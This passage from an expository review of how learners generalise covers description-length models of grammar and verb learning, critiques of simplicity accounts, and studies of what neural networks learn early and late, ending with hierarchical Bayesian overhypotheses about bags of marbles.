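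Hsu and colleagues describe a later result that limits how much an ideal learner can overgeneralise. This learner considers every hypothesis a computer could represent and favours the short ones. As each word arrives, it gives some probability to continuations that the language forbids. Over an endless series of words, the expected sum of these probabilities is at most *K* ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 × *K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the language. For a language with a million-bit program, the limit is about 1.4 million expected ungrammatical guesses, so the error rate must eventually approach zero. A similar limit applies to serious underestimates of what the language allows.

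No computer could run this learner, and the theorem assumes that nobody ever makes a grammatical mistake. The theorem also concerns the long run. A learner could make all its permitted errors in the first few years, so the result guarantees nothing about what happens after ten words.

The arithmetic for small samples doesn't fit Linzen and Gallagher's results very well. Their participants heard five of the six voiced consonants, so each word favours a rule with exactly those five by only 6 to 5. If the odds start at 20 to 1 for the voiced rule, the narrower rule should become the more likely one at the seventeenth word and be ahead by about 73 to 1 after forty. But participants kept accepting the missing consonant. Perhaps their prior odds were above 1,400 to 1, or perhaps they didn't take the training words to be random draws.

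### Verbs with gaps in their use

Children say sentences such as *Don't you fall me down*. Many English verbs work both with and without an object, as in *I broke the vase* and *The vase broke*, but *fall* and *disappear* never take an object and *cut* normally requires one. A child who says *goed* will keep hearing *went* instead, and the more familiar form can replace *goed*. English has no corresponding form to replace *I disappeared the rabbit*, and Baker regarded gaps of this kind as the truly difficult cases.

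Onnis, Roberts and Chater (2002), in *Simplicity*, asked whether description length could explain how children recover from these errors. They first counted how often adults used 36 verbs with and without an object in CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations that includes nearly ten million words of speech to children. Sixteen of the verbs occurred both ways, ten only without an object, and ten only with one. *Fall*, for example, occurred 2,945 times, always without an object.

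They then made an artificial language with the same structure. It had 36 nouns and 36 verbs, and each sentence was one noun and one verb in either order. The two orders stood for the two ways of using a verb. Ten verbs never occurred in noun-first sentences, and another ten never occurred in verb-first ones. These restrictions applied to all 36 nouns, so the language excluded 720 of the 2,592 possible sentences.

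Onnis and colleagues compared two grammars for this language. The simpler one had no exceptions, so it allowed the equivalent of *I disappeared the rabbit*. The other listed all 720 banned sentences. Without exceptions, the first word of a sentence could be any of 72 and the second any of 36, so specifying a sentence took log₂ 72 + log₂ 36 = 11.3 bits. With the exceptions there were fewer possibilities, so the average sentence took 10.9 bits. The list of exceptions itself took about 7,500 bits, because specifying a banned sentence takes nearly as many bits as specifying a permitted one.

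| Sentences heard | No exceptions (thousands of bits) | 720 exceptions (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| 8,000 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| 16,000 | 181.5 | 181.8 |
| 20,000 | 226.9 | 225.4 |
| 24,000 | 272.2 | 268.9 |

(Onnis and colleagues label these figures as bytes, but their formulas give thousands of bits. For example, 4,000 sentences at 11.3 bits each take about 45,400 bits, which they print as 45.4.) The exceptions save 0.45 bits a sentence, so they make up for their own length after about 16,600 sentences. Until then, the grammar that produces the errors gives the shorter total description.

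The simulation shows that a learner could in principle recover without correction, but it isn't a realistic model of how a child does so. The program processed the sentences in a single batch, treated all verbs as equally common, and compared only two grammars, one with no exceptions and one with all 720. Real verbs differ enormously in frequency, so a ban on *fall* with an object should be justified much sooner than the same ban on *disappear*, which occurred only 73 times in the transcripts. Onnis and colleagues suggest checking whether children stop making errors with common verbs first.

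*Addressing the Learnability of Verb Subcategorization with Bayesian Inference*, by Dowman (2000), goes further by having a program find its own grammar. Dowman used verbs of giving. English allows both *John gave a painting to the museum* and *John gave the museum a painting*, but *donated* takes only the first pattern. The program received 150 sentences and no information about meaning. *Gave*, *passed* and *lent* occurred equally often in both patterns. *Donated* was about as common as each of them, but occurred only in the first pattern. *Sent* occurred once, also in the first pattern.

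The program started with a grammar in which any word could follow any other. It then made random changes, such as adding, deleting or altering a rule, and recalculated the description length. It kept every change that shortened the total and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally kept one that lengthened it, though less often as the search went on. Dowman ran the search several times and took the best result. The grammar grew from 190 bits to 321, but the encoding of the sentences shrank from 3,255 bits to 1,382.

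In the final grammar, *donated* had a class of its own, while *sent* was in the regular class with *gave*, *passed* and *lent*. Neither *donated* nor *sent* had occurred in the second pattern in the program's input. A regular verb is about equally likely to occur in either pattern, so a separate class for a verb found in only one saves roughly one bit each time the verb occurs. For *donated*, this saved some 37 bits, enough to offset the bits needed for the additional rules, but for *sent* it would have saved only one. When Dowman supplied fewer sentences, the program no longer separated *donated* and allowed it in both patterns.

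This matches how children learn verbs. They overuse the restricted verbs at first and eventually learn which ones are restricted. They also readily extend a new verb from the first pattern to the second, as Gropen and colleagues found in 1989 with invented verbs. But Dowman's sentences were few and artificial, and he says the search would take far too long on real speech.

Yang's Tolerance Principle also predicts that children will overgeneralise verbs of giving and later stop, but for a different reason. In Yang's account, children give up the rule once they have learned too many verbs that break it. In Dowman's model, they keep the rule but stop applying it to a verb once they have heard that verb often enough in only one pattern. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how often children hear one verb that breaks the rule while keeping the number of such verbs the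 same.

### Grammars for the speech a child hears

Perfors and colleagues applied the argument to whole grammars, using what adults said in the recordings of Adam, one of the children in Yang's analysis. They replaced each word with its category, so that *the dog chased a cat* became determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. After they removed the most complicated sentences, 21,671 remained, with 2,336 different patterns. They also made smaller sets of only the more frequent patterns.

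They compared four kinds of grammar. A memorised list allows only the patterns already heard. An "anything goes" grammar lets any category follow any other. A word-by-word grammar builds sentences in one direction and can't reuse a phrase as a unit in different positions. A phrase-structure grammar can reuse phrases this way, so the same rules produce *the little dog* at the start of a sentence, at the end or after a preposition. The four kinds started out equally probable, but within each kind simpler grammars had higher priors.

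The table gives the combined description length of the data and the best hand-built grammar of each kind. Lengths are in nats (natural logarithms) rather than bits, and the lowest figure in each row marks the preferred grammar.

| Sentence patterns | Memorised list | Anything goes | Word-by-word | Phrase-structure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 116 | 130 | 138 | 182 | Memorised list |
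| 37 | 764 | 476 | 573 | 551 | Anything goes |
| 67 | 1,480 | 764 | 875 | 856 | Anything goes |
| 268 | 7,337 | 3,338 | 2,892 | 2,730 | Phrase-structure |
| 465 | 13,466 | 6,034 | 4,772 | 4,649 | Phrase-structure |
| 2,336 | 85,730 | 40,365 | 27,779 | 27,678 | Phrase-structure |

The eight most common patterns average only 1.6 words, so there is little to gain from a rule. With 37 patterns, the list scores 630 for complexity and the "anything goes" grammar only 201 (lower is better). The list predicts the data better, scoring 134 against 275, but not by enough to make up the difference. With all 2,336 patterns, "anything goes" is still very simple, at 257, but it scores 40,108 for prediction. The best phrase-structure grammar is more complex, at 1,567, but predicts the data much better, at 26,111.

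The winning grammar therefore starts as the narrowest possible, becomes the broadest possible, then settles in between. Simplicity can favour memorising when there is very little to memorise, so the first stage looks like the narrow-first view, in which children begin with fixed expressions.

Perfors and colleagues warn against treating the rows as stages of childhood, because they divided the patterns by frequency and not by Adam's age. When they divided the recordings by age instead, a phrase-structure grammar won every time, even on a single hour of speech recorded when Adam was two years and three months old. That hour contained enough variety to make both memorising and "anything goes" too expensive. (The model took it for granted that the child could already classify words and remember whole sentences.)

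The phrase-structure grammars also accepted the grammatical question *Can eagles that are alive fly?*, although no sentence of that form occurred in the data, and rejected the ungrammatical *Are eagles that alive can fly?* The "anything goes" grammar accepted both questions, while the memorised list and the word-by-word grammars rejected both.

The result depends heavily on whether the learner counts each pattern once or every time it occurs. When Perfors and colleagues counted all 21,671 sentences separately, word-by-word grammars won easily. This gave almost ten times as much data but no more variety, so the repetitions favoured grammars that closely fitted the heard sentences over those that also allowed unheard patterns. Perfors and colleagues respond that people probably store common expressions such as *How's it going?* and repeat them whole. They added such a store to the model and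 used the model to estimate how many sentences came from memory. The phrase-structure grammar won again, scoring 133,659 against 133,958 (lower is better), though the search covered only some of the possible divisions between remembered and newly built sentences. The simplicity argument for phrase structure therefore needs an extra but plausible assumption about memory.

### How much depends on the description language

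A rule's simplicity depends on the learner's vocabulary. A learner with no term for voicing has to list consonants individually, which changes the totals. Naming one consonant out of twelve takes 3.6 bits, so the rule for [b] and [d] takes 7.2 bits and the rule for all six voiced consonants takes 21.5. Like the learner in the first example, this one prefers simpler rules, but it never starts broad.

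The verb simulation is just as sensitive to notation. Onnis and colleagues had to list 720 banned sentences because their grammar couldn't express a general rule about a verb. If it could say "this verb never occurs in this order", 20 statements would be enough. Each would take 6.2 bits to pick out one of 72 combinations of verb and order, or about 123 bits for all 20. Adding them would shorten the total description after about 270 sentences, rather than 16,600. The simulation predicts that errors will disappear, but when they disappear depends almost entirely on the notation.

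Advocates of simplicity often answer this objection with the invariance theorem. It says that for any object, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce it in two general-purpose programming languages differ by no more than a fixed amount, because a programmer can always write a translator from one language to the other. The psychologist Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, objects that a fixed amount can still reverse which of two objects is simpler. For example, multiplying is as simple as adding in a language that has both operations built in, but more complicated in a language that has only addition.

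The theorem is useful when data is endless, because any fixed number of bits eventually becomes negligible, but it doesn't help with three words. There, a difference of 4.3 bits decides the outcome, and a translator would take far more than that. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is crucial for practical learning. They add that people presumably share a mental language, and that earlier generations of speakers will have shaped English and other languages to suit it. This would explain why children have the right description language, but researchers still have to find out what it is.

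Endress mentions that researchers can work backwards from what people find easy to learn to the terms those people must be using, though he notes that description length is rarely used this way. The approach risks circularity if researchers infer the terms from the same behaviour they want to explain. They can avoid this by inferring the terms from one set of experiments and using them to predict the results of another.

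In most of this work, the researchers supply the candidate grammars themselves. Onnis and colleagues wrote both of theirs. Perfors and colleagues built their main grammars by hand, then used computer searches to improve them and to look for better word-by-word grammars from scratch. The searches changed the scores but not which kind of grammar won at each corpus size. If they missed a better phrase-structure grammar, finding it would only strengthen the conclusion, but a much better word-by-word grammar could overturn it. Showing that the right grammar would win a comparison also doesn't show that a child would ever come up with it. Of the three models, only Dowman's had to find its grammar without starting from a hand-built one, and it did so on 150 very simple sentences.

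Comparing two hand-written grammars can still yield a testable prediction. English speakers can say *He's taller than she is* but not *He is taller than she's*, and a grammar with that restriction is longer than one without it. Hsu and Chater calculated how much English a learner would need to encounter to justify the extra length of such restrictions. Their estimates ranged from a few months' worth to more than a lifetime's. Hsu and colleagues then asked 200 native speakers to judge sentences with 15 of these constructions. People tended to prefer the grammatical version more strongly when the restriction was predicted to be learnable sooner, with a correlation of 0.67. This is decent evidence that something like the calculated trade-off matters, but the estimates depend partly on the number of relevant examples, so another theory that relies on frequency might predict a similar ranking.

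### Simple or just easy?

Endress also makes a more basic objection, arguing that people prefer hypotheses that are easy for them to process, which are only sometimes the formally simple ones. For example, people notice that a shape is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it consists of two identical halves side by side. Yet the symmetrical shape takes one more operation to make, because the half has to be flipped as well as copied and moved.

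His strongest cases involve a single rule that is easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Adults readily learn sequences of the form "A, A, B" when the repeated items are vowels, but tend to miss the same pattern in consonants. In an experiment by Endress and Hauser, adults failed to learn the repetition in sequences such as noun, noun, verb. They could learn other regularities over nouns and verbs, as well as repetitions over categories such as animals and clothes. The repetition rule has the same form in each case, so its length can't explain the difference.

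Where people do seem to prefer simplicity, Endress suggests other reasons. When participants in an experiment by Tania Lombrozo had to explain an alien's two symptoms, most chose one disease that caused both over two separate diseases. One cause may simply be easier to remember, because it ties the symptoms together. He also doubts that people minimise description length at all, given how much they can remember. By his calculation, a learner who did so and heard *dog* repeated for half a minute, then *pig* for another half, should conclude that the words are *dogdogdog* and *pigpigpig*, and should arrive at still longer words if the whole recording were twice as long. (That calculation also depends on the choice of code.)

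Endress is equally sceptical of the size principle. He objects that to apply it to the word *dog*, a child would apparently need to know how many dogs there are, and the United States alone has an estimated 70 million. But the calculation requires only relative sizes. In the invented language, the factor of three for each word would be the same if the two categories had two million and six million members. A child might well have a rough sense that there are many more dogs than Dalmatians. Endress suggests instead that people who see a new word applied to three Dalmatians may be surprised that the dogs are all of one breed, but surprise at such a coincidence is very close to what the size principle measures.

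There is also direct evidence that formal simplicity matters in learning sound patterns. Durvasula and Liter (2020), in *There is a simplicity bias when generalizing from ambiguous data*, cite experiments in which adults and children learned patterns based on a single feature more easily than more complex ones. Endress could reply that listeners detect a feature like voicing automatically, which makes such patterns easy to process as well as short to state.

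The disagreement is then smaller than it first appears. Endress wants any measure of simplicity to start from the operations that people find easy, and someone who measures description length can accept that as a way to choose the description language. These operations may differ between vowels and consonants, in which case the same rule would have a different length for each. The remaining question is how many words it takes to change a learner's mind. Ease of processing can explain why a learner tries "voiced" before "[b] or [d]", but it doesn't by itself determine that number. Description length gives a definite number, three words in the first example, once a researcher has fixed the terms for stating rules and assumed that the words are random draws.

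## The view that breadth comes from how neural networks are trained

A neural network learns when a training program changes its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next. Networks often learn broad distinctions before fine ones, even though nobody gives the program a list of rules to choose from, a prior, or the goal of shortening a description. Some researchers therefore attribute early breadth to the training procedure.

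Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The weights start small and random, so the first predictions are worthless. The program feeds in an example, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, with larger adjustments to the weights that make more difference. It does the same for the next example, and usually runs through the whole set many times.

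A network with just two weights shows why some things take longer to learn than others. It multiplies its input by the first weight and the result by the second. Suppose the input is 1, the right answer is 2 and both weights start at 0.1, so the first prediction is 0.01. Changing either weight has little effect at first, because the other weight shrinks the change to a tenth, so both weights grow slowly. But each one speeds up the other as it grows, and after a long wait the prediction rises quickly and levels off near 2. If the right answer were 4, the early errors would be about twice as large, the weights would grow about twice as fast, and the quick rise would come in roughly half the time.

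### Two birds and two trees

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) showed that the same thing happens in a network that learns facts about many items. The network takes an item such as "canary", passes it through a middle layer, and outputs a list of predicted properties. It is called a deep linear network because its two layers of weights only multiply and add. A single layer could compute anything these two can, but it would learn differently.

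Saxe and colleagues split the table of facts into patterns. Each pattern links a group of items to the properties that tend to go with them, and has a strength (mathematicians call it a singular value) that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The network learns a pattern of strength *s* in a time of about

t = (τ ÷ s) × ln(s ÷ ε)

where τ depends on the size of the training steps and ε is the small strength each pattern has at the start. The logarithm changes slowly, so a pattern twice as strong takes a little over half as long.

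A simple example has four items: a canary, a robin, an oak and a pine. All four grow, the birds move, and the trees have roots. Each also has its own property: the canary is yellow, the robin has a red breast, the oak bears acorns and the pine bears cones. The table gives the strength of each pattern and the number of passes through the four items the network needs to learn half of it, with a step size of 0.01 and a starting strength of 0.001. The last column shows what the network would predict for the canary if it had fully learned that pattern and all the stronger ones but none of the weaker ones, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

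| Pattern | Strength | Passes | Predictions for the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four items | 2.65 | 149 | Grows 1, moves 0.5, roots 0.5, yellow 0.25, red breast 0.25 |
| Birds against trees | 1.73 | 215 | Grows 1, moves 1, roots 0, yellow 0.5, red breast 0.5 |
| Canary against robin | 1.00 | 345 | Grows 1, moves 1, roots 0, yellow 1, red breast 0 |

The split between oak and pine also takes 345 passes. The stages overlap only slightly. At pass 215, when the network is halfway to separating birds from trees, it has learned 97% of the average and 7% of the difference between the two birds. Saxe and colleagues call this sequence progressive differentiation. In a single-layer network, learning does not depend on a second weight growing, so the network learns half of every pattern by pass 69 and shows no such sequence.

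The canary never had a red breast, but the network's prediction that it has one rises to about 0.38 near pass 260 before falling to 0. It doesn't reach the 0.5 in the table because the network begins to distinguish the canary from the robin before it has finished separating birds from trees. Saxe and colleagues compare these temporary errors to false beliefs that children hold but were probably never taught, such as that worms have bones.

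The network also generalises more narrowly as training goes on. Suppose it learns that the canary has some new property, and that only the weights from the middle layer to that property change, so the old facts stay intact. The property then spreads more strongly to items whose middle-layer activity is more like the canary's. After the first stage in the table, it spreads in full to all four items. After the second, it still spreads in full to the robin but at only 21% strength to the oak. After the third, it spreads at 37% strength to the robin and 14% to the oak. Similarly, in studies that Saxe and colleagues cite, younger children extend a property like "warm-blooded" to more distant relatives than older children do.

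The network learns broad patterns first only when they are stronger than the finer ones. If each of the four items had ten properties of its own instead of one, the network would be halfway to separating birds from trees at pass 118 and halfway to separating canary from robin almost as early, at pass 127. Saxe and colleagues also describe data in which the members of each broad category differ so sharply that the network learns the finer distinctions first. The theory therefore can't predict that broad distinctions will come first for a given set of facts until someone has measured the patterns in them.

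### The average answer in networks and people

The first row of the table describes a learner that gives the same answer for every item. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved that a deep linear network first learns the best single answer to give for every item, the "optimal constant solution", if the data are suitably symmetrical and the network has bias terms. In this kind of network, that answer is the average of all the right answers. A bias term is a weight that raises or lowers an output by the same amount for every input, and is unrelated to inductive bias.

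They then gave people and networks the same task, which was to learn which three plants went with each of eight planets. The plants formed a three-level hierarchy, and a plant at the top level went with more planets than one at the bottom. Ten people trained for about an hour a day over three days, with 160 ordinary trials a day. On each trial they saw a planet, chose three plants, and had to try again until they got all three right. For networks that classify images, handwritten digits replaced the planets.

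Rubruck and colleagues scored how often a learner correctly left out a plant that didn't belong. Random guessing gives the same score at all three levels. A learner that follows the overall average will choose the common, top-level plants too often, so its score at that level should drop. In people and in the deep linear and image networks, the score dropped early in training and then recovered. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without the drop. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

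In the first group, the differences between levels changed from day to day (p = 0.006), but the test used whole-day averages, so the evidence for a brief early drop comes from the learning curves and the second group. The cause in people is also uncertain. Image networks without bias terms still started with the average when given ordinary digits, but not when Rubruck and colleagues placed each kind of digit in a separate part of a larger picture so that the kinds didn't overlap. Either the network's design or the similarity of the inputs can therefore produce the effect, and Rubruck and colleagues say their experiment can't determine which one causes it in people.

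A learner that gives an average answer generalises broadly, but only because it hasn't yet connected its answers to the opening sound. At this stage of learning the invented language, it would accept *zini*, *dimu* and *talu* equally often.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

Larger networks go through a similar sequence with the statistics of their data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers begin with the average value of each pixel and the way pairs of pixels vary together. They use relationships among three or more pixels only later. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which takes each step after one example or a small batch.)

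Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by altering images from one of ten classes, such as trucks, to have the pixel averages and pairwise pixel relationships of another class, such as birds. A network that relied only on those statistics would classify the altered trucks as birds. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the altered images to the new class, when guessing would give 10%. By the end of training the figure was often below 10%, because the networks had come to rely on more complex features that the alteration had not changed.

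Belrose and colleagues found the same order in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They generated nonsense text in which single words (or pieces of words) had the right frequencies but came in random order, and other text in which neighbouring pairs also had the right frequencies. The models became good at predicting the first kind before the second. Their predictions were best somewhere between training steps 64 and 256, then got worse until about step 1,000 as they became suited to real sentences. The models later improved again through in-context learning, in which a trained model uses material in its prompt without any change to its weights. By then, they could infer the statistics of a nonsense passage from its opening.

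A model that knows only word frequencies allows words in any order, much like the "anything goes" grammar that Perfors and colleagues found best for a small set of sentence patterns. A model that knows about neighbouring pairs is closer to their word-by-word grammar. The similarity is suggestive, but Perfors and colleagues got their sequence of grammars by adding up description lengths for sets of different sizes, while the other sequence comes from following a single model through training.

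Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that any model with adjustable weights that learns to classify by this method picks up simple statistics first. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) endorses the conjecture. Experiments on images and text cannot establish a claim this broad, because even crude statistics help a good deal with classifying both.

### A preference that exists before training

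Networks may favour simple rules before they are trained on any data. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that random weights are far more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, examined this with functions that answer yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven 0s and 1s. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. The probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

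A random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity, so most settings of the weights do not encode simple functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability of an individual function but doubles the number of functions, and the two effects cancel. The earlier prior over pairs and classes of opening consonants had the same form. If every function were equally likely instead, a function chosen at random would almost always be complex.

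Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by starting with a wider spread of random weights. With a spread of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was no longer enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 strings until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly on very complex targets. A learner with no preference did no better than chance on any target, as the counting argument for bias predicts.

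These results suggest that training matters less than the title of this view implies. Mingard and colleagues predicted fairly accurately which levels of complexity gradient descent would reach, using only Bayes' rule and the functions that random weights produce. Much of the preference for simplicity was therefore present in the network's design and starting weights. Saxe and colleagues explain the order in which a network learns patterns during training, so both accounts can be right.

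### More training or more examples

In these studies, "more learning" sometimes means more passes through the same examples and sometimes a larger set of examples. The two are easy to confuse because a learning curve usually rises in both cases.

Repeated passes through the same data can change what a network learns by gradient descent, but they leave the posterior from Bayes' rule unchanged. Early in training, the network extended the canary's new property fully to the oak. Later it hardly did so at all, although the facts about the four items never changed. The network narrowed because it was still learning from evidence that had been there since the first pass. Under the size principle, a learner narrows because new examples keep falling inside the smaller category. A network's behaviour over repeated passes can't show whether people narrow for that reason, and a successful prediction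 about larger sets of examples can't show that learners go through a broad stage on a small set.

| Evidence | What increased |
|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues, birds and trees | Passes through the same items |
| Rubruck and colleagues, planets and plants | Practice on the same eight planets |
| Belrose and colleagues, images | Mostly passes through the same images |
| Belrose and colleagues, language models | Training and new text together |
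| Mingard and colleagues, strings of 0s and 1s | Number of different training strings |

At step 1,024, when the image networks relied heavily on simple statistics, they had gone through their 50,000 pictures only two or three times. By the end of training, they had done so about 170 times. In the experiment in the last row, Mingard and colleagues varied the number of training strings and stopped training as soon as a network made no errors. With few strings, the networks learned functions of many different complexities, but as the number of strings grew, they increasingly learned functions about as complex as the target.

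Experiments with people often change the number of different examples and the amount of practice together. In Linzen and Gallagher's experiments, the groups that heard more words also had more practice with the opening consonants. To separate the two, an experimenter could give one group forty different words and another group five words eight times each. If people treat the repetitions as copies rather than new examples, the size principle predicts more narrowing in the first group. If the amount of practice matters instead, both groups should narrow about equally.

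### Networks that memorise first

Some networks first learn a solution that works only on their training examples and find a general one much later. Alethea Power and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2022. They trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after 96, and held back half of the sums. On division, a network got almost all its training sums right within about a thousand steps but still failed on the held-back sums. It became nearly perfect on those only after close to a million steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

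The training set stayed the same, so new evidence can't explain the change. A common explanation is that the network can memorise quickly but only with large weights, while a general method takes longer to form but works with smaller ones. Many training programs continually shrink the weights, which gradually favours the general method. Power and colleagues found that shrinking the weights helped a great deal, and that networks with fewer training sums took much longer to generalise.

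The task may explain why these networks don't start with broad generalisations. In clock arithmetic, knowing only one of the two numbers gives almost no information about the answer, and no answer is much more common than the others. Simple statistics such as averages are nearly useless, so the network has no strong, coarse pattern to learn first. If this is right, grokking fits Saxe and colleagues' account reasonably well, but it is a clear exception to any general rule that networks start broad.

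### Learning a counting rule from a hundred strings

Artificial languages allow a stricter test, since the experimenter knows exactly which strings belong. A common one contains *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* and so on, with the *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s. The network is trained only on strings that belong to the language. It reads one letter at a time and predicts the next, and it can get the end of a long string right only if it has counted the *a*s.

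Earlier studies used training sets of very different sizes, so their results were hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) proposed a score that rewards generalising further from less data. To score *b*, a network must learn from 1,000 ÷ *b* strings and then pass a test on 1,000 × *b* new ones, starting with those just longer than the longest training string. A score of 10, for example, requires training on 100 strings and passing a test on 10,000.

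They compared four kinds of network. One was an LSTM, a standard design with a built-in memory, and two others had extra memory attached. The fourth kind minimised description length, with the network itself as the hypothesis. In each cell of the table, the first score allows errors on 0.5% of the predictable letters and the second allows none. (For the bracket languages, the allowance applies to the probability the network gives to impossible symbols.)

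| Language | LSTM | Stack memory | Flexible memory | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*s, then as many *b*s | 10 / below 1 | 10 / below 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| The same, then as many *c*s | Below 1 | 2 / below 1 | 10 / below 1 | Below 1 |
| The same, then as many *d*s | Below 1 | 1 / below 1 | 4 / below 1 | Below 1 |
| *a*s, *b*s, then a *c* for each | Below 1 | 10 / below 1 | 4 / below 1 | 4 / 4 |
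| Balanced round brackets | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Balanced round and square brackets | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |

The gap between the two scores shows how broadly the networks generalised. A network that keeps predicting *b* after the first one makes only one error per string, at the end. In strings thousands of letters long, that error is well within the 0.5% allowed. Such a network has learned that *b*s follow *a*s but not how many, so its rule is broader than the right one. Only the description-length networks kept their scores when no errors were allowed. They learned the first language from 100 strings, none with more than 20 *a*s, and the best network was still correct at 35,000.

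This comparison changed several things at once. The number of bits needed to describe a network changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Lan and colleagues used an evolutionary search instead. The search made random changes to a population of 500 networks, which could affect their structure as well as their weights, and kept the better ones. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced the method and proved that some of the resulting networks are correct for strings of any length.

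*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares a hand-built LSTM that counts perfectly with the best of 3,360 trained LSTMs of the same size, to isolate the effect of the training objective. The trained network learned from strings with up to 21 *a*s and was correct up to 72, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one *b* missing. Both networks predicted the training strings about equally well.

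Programmers often add a penalty for large weights to discourage memorising. With one common penalty, the best score anywhere near the hand-built network was 250, against 16.7 near the trained one, where lower is better. The penalty favoured the wrong network because the perfect one counts with a few large weights. Description length reversed the ranking, at 3,920 against 5,880. It charges for precision instead of size, so a weight of 1/10 is cheap and a weight of 1,117/50,000 is expensive, although the second number is smaller. (Lan and colleagues could examine only small regions around each network, so better solutions may exist elsewhere.)

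The same experiment is a counterexample to the idea that long training eventually produces generalisation. The best network trained with early stopping, which ends training when performance on a separate set of strings stops improving, got 77.3% of the predictable letters right in the final test. The best one trained without early stopping or a penalty got 65.0%. More passes through a fixed set apparently made these networks worse, although they had helped Power's.

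Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages, including a tiny fragment of English with sentences such as *dogs think that dogs sleep*. They started each search from a network that already knew the language, to see whether the objective would preserve it. On the English fragment, the description-length search cut the network from 870 bits to 414, and its predictions on test strings were 2.0% worse than the best possible. Predictions were 12.6% and 21.0% worse with two common penalties on large weights, and 39.4% worse with no penalty. The advantage was smaller when the search could change only the weights, and every method then stayed within 1.3% of the best possible score on the three simplest languages.

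Shortening a network can also make it too narrow. The 414-bit network gave zero probability to at least one continuation that the English fragment allows.

An experiment that starts from the correct network can show that an objective would keep it, but a real learner has to find that network first. The description-length networks failed on three of the six languages in the 2023 comparison. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the search, which in earlier work had missed hand-built networks with shorter descriptions than the ones it found. Gradient descent searches much more efficiently but can't minimise description length directly. When Abudy and colleagues applied gradient descent to perfect networks for three of the languages, with the usual penalties or none, it moved the weights away from the correct solution every time.

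## The view that the bias is learned from earlier experience

A child who has found that cups are shaped like one another, and that the same is true of balls and spoons, has some reason to expect it of *zups* too, even before learning what a zup is. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term overhypothesis for this sort of general belief about a kind of category or rule. An overhypothesis acts as an inductive bias when the learner meets a new category, but the learner may have acquired it from earlier categories.

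### Bags of marbles

In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but here it seems safe to infer that the others are black too.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, describe the stack with two numbers. The first, β, is the average share of black marbles across the bags. The second, α, measures how mixed the individual bags are. When α is close to zero, each bag is almost all one colour, and when it is large, every bag has roughly the same mix as the whole stack. If a learner knows both numbers and draws one black marble from a new bag, the chance that the next one is also black is

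(1 + αβ) ÷ (1 + α)

In effect, the learner starts with α imaginary marbles from the bag, of which a fraction β are black, and then adds the real marble. In the table, β is one half.

| α | Next marble black, after one black | Two matching marbles from each of 20 bags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (well-mixed bags) | 55% | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 (nearly uniform bags) | 99% | 82% |

The last column shows how a learner can infer α from experience. A matching pair from each of 20 bags is about 260 times as probable when α is 0.02 as when it is 1. A learner who follows Bayes' rule will therefore shift strongly towards believing that bags are uniform. This is the size principle applied one level up, since the overhypothesis that allows less variety gains the most support when the bags show little variety.

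Kemp and colleagues gave their model data from ten bags of all-white marbles and ten bags of all-black marbles. Given one black marble from a new bag, the model then predicted that 99% of that bag was black. A version with α and β fixed in advance predicted 75%, regardless of how many earlier bags it was given.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In a 1983 study, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but that far fewer were obese, often explaining that skin colour varies little within a tribe while weight varies a lot. How far they generalised from one example depended on what they already believed about each feature.

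The model also predicts that, if a teacher can show a learner only 64 marbles, the learner will find out most from two marbles in each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals a lot about those two bags but little about bags in general. Drawing one from each of 64 bags reveals nothing about uniformity, because there is no second marble from the same bag to compare it with.

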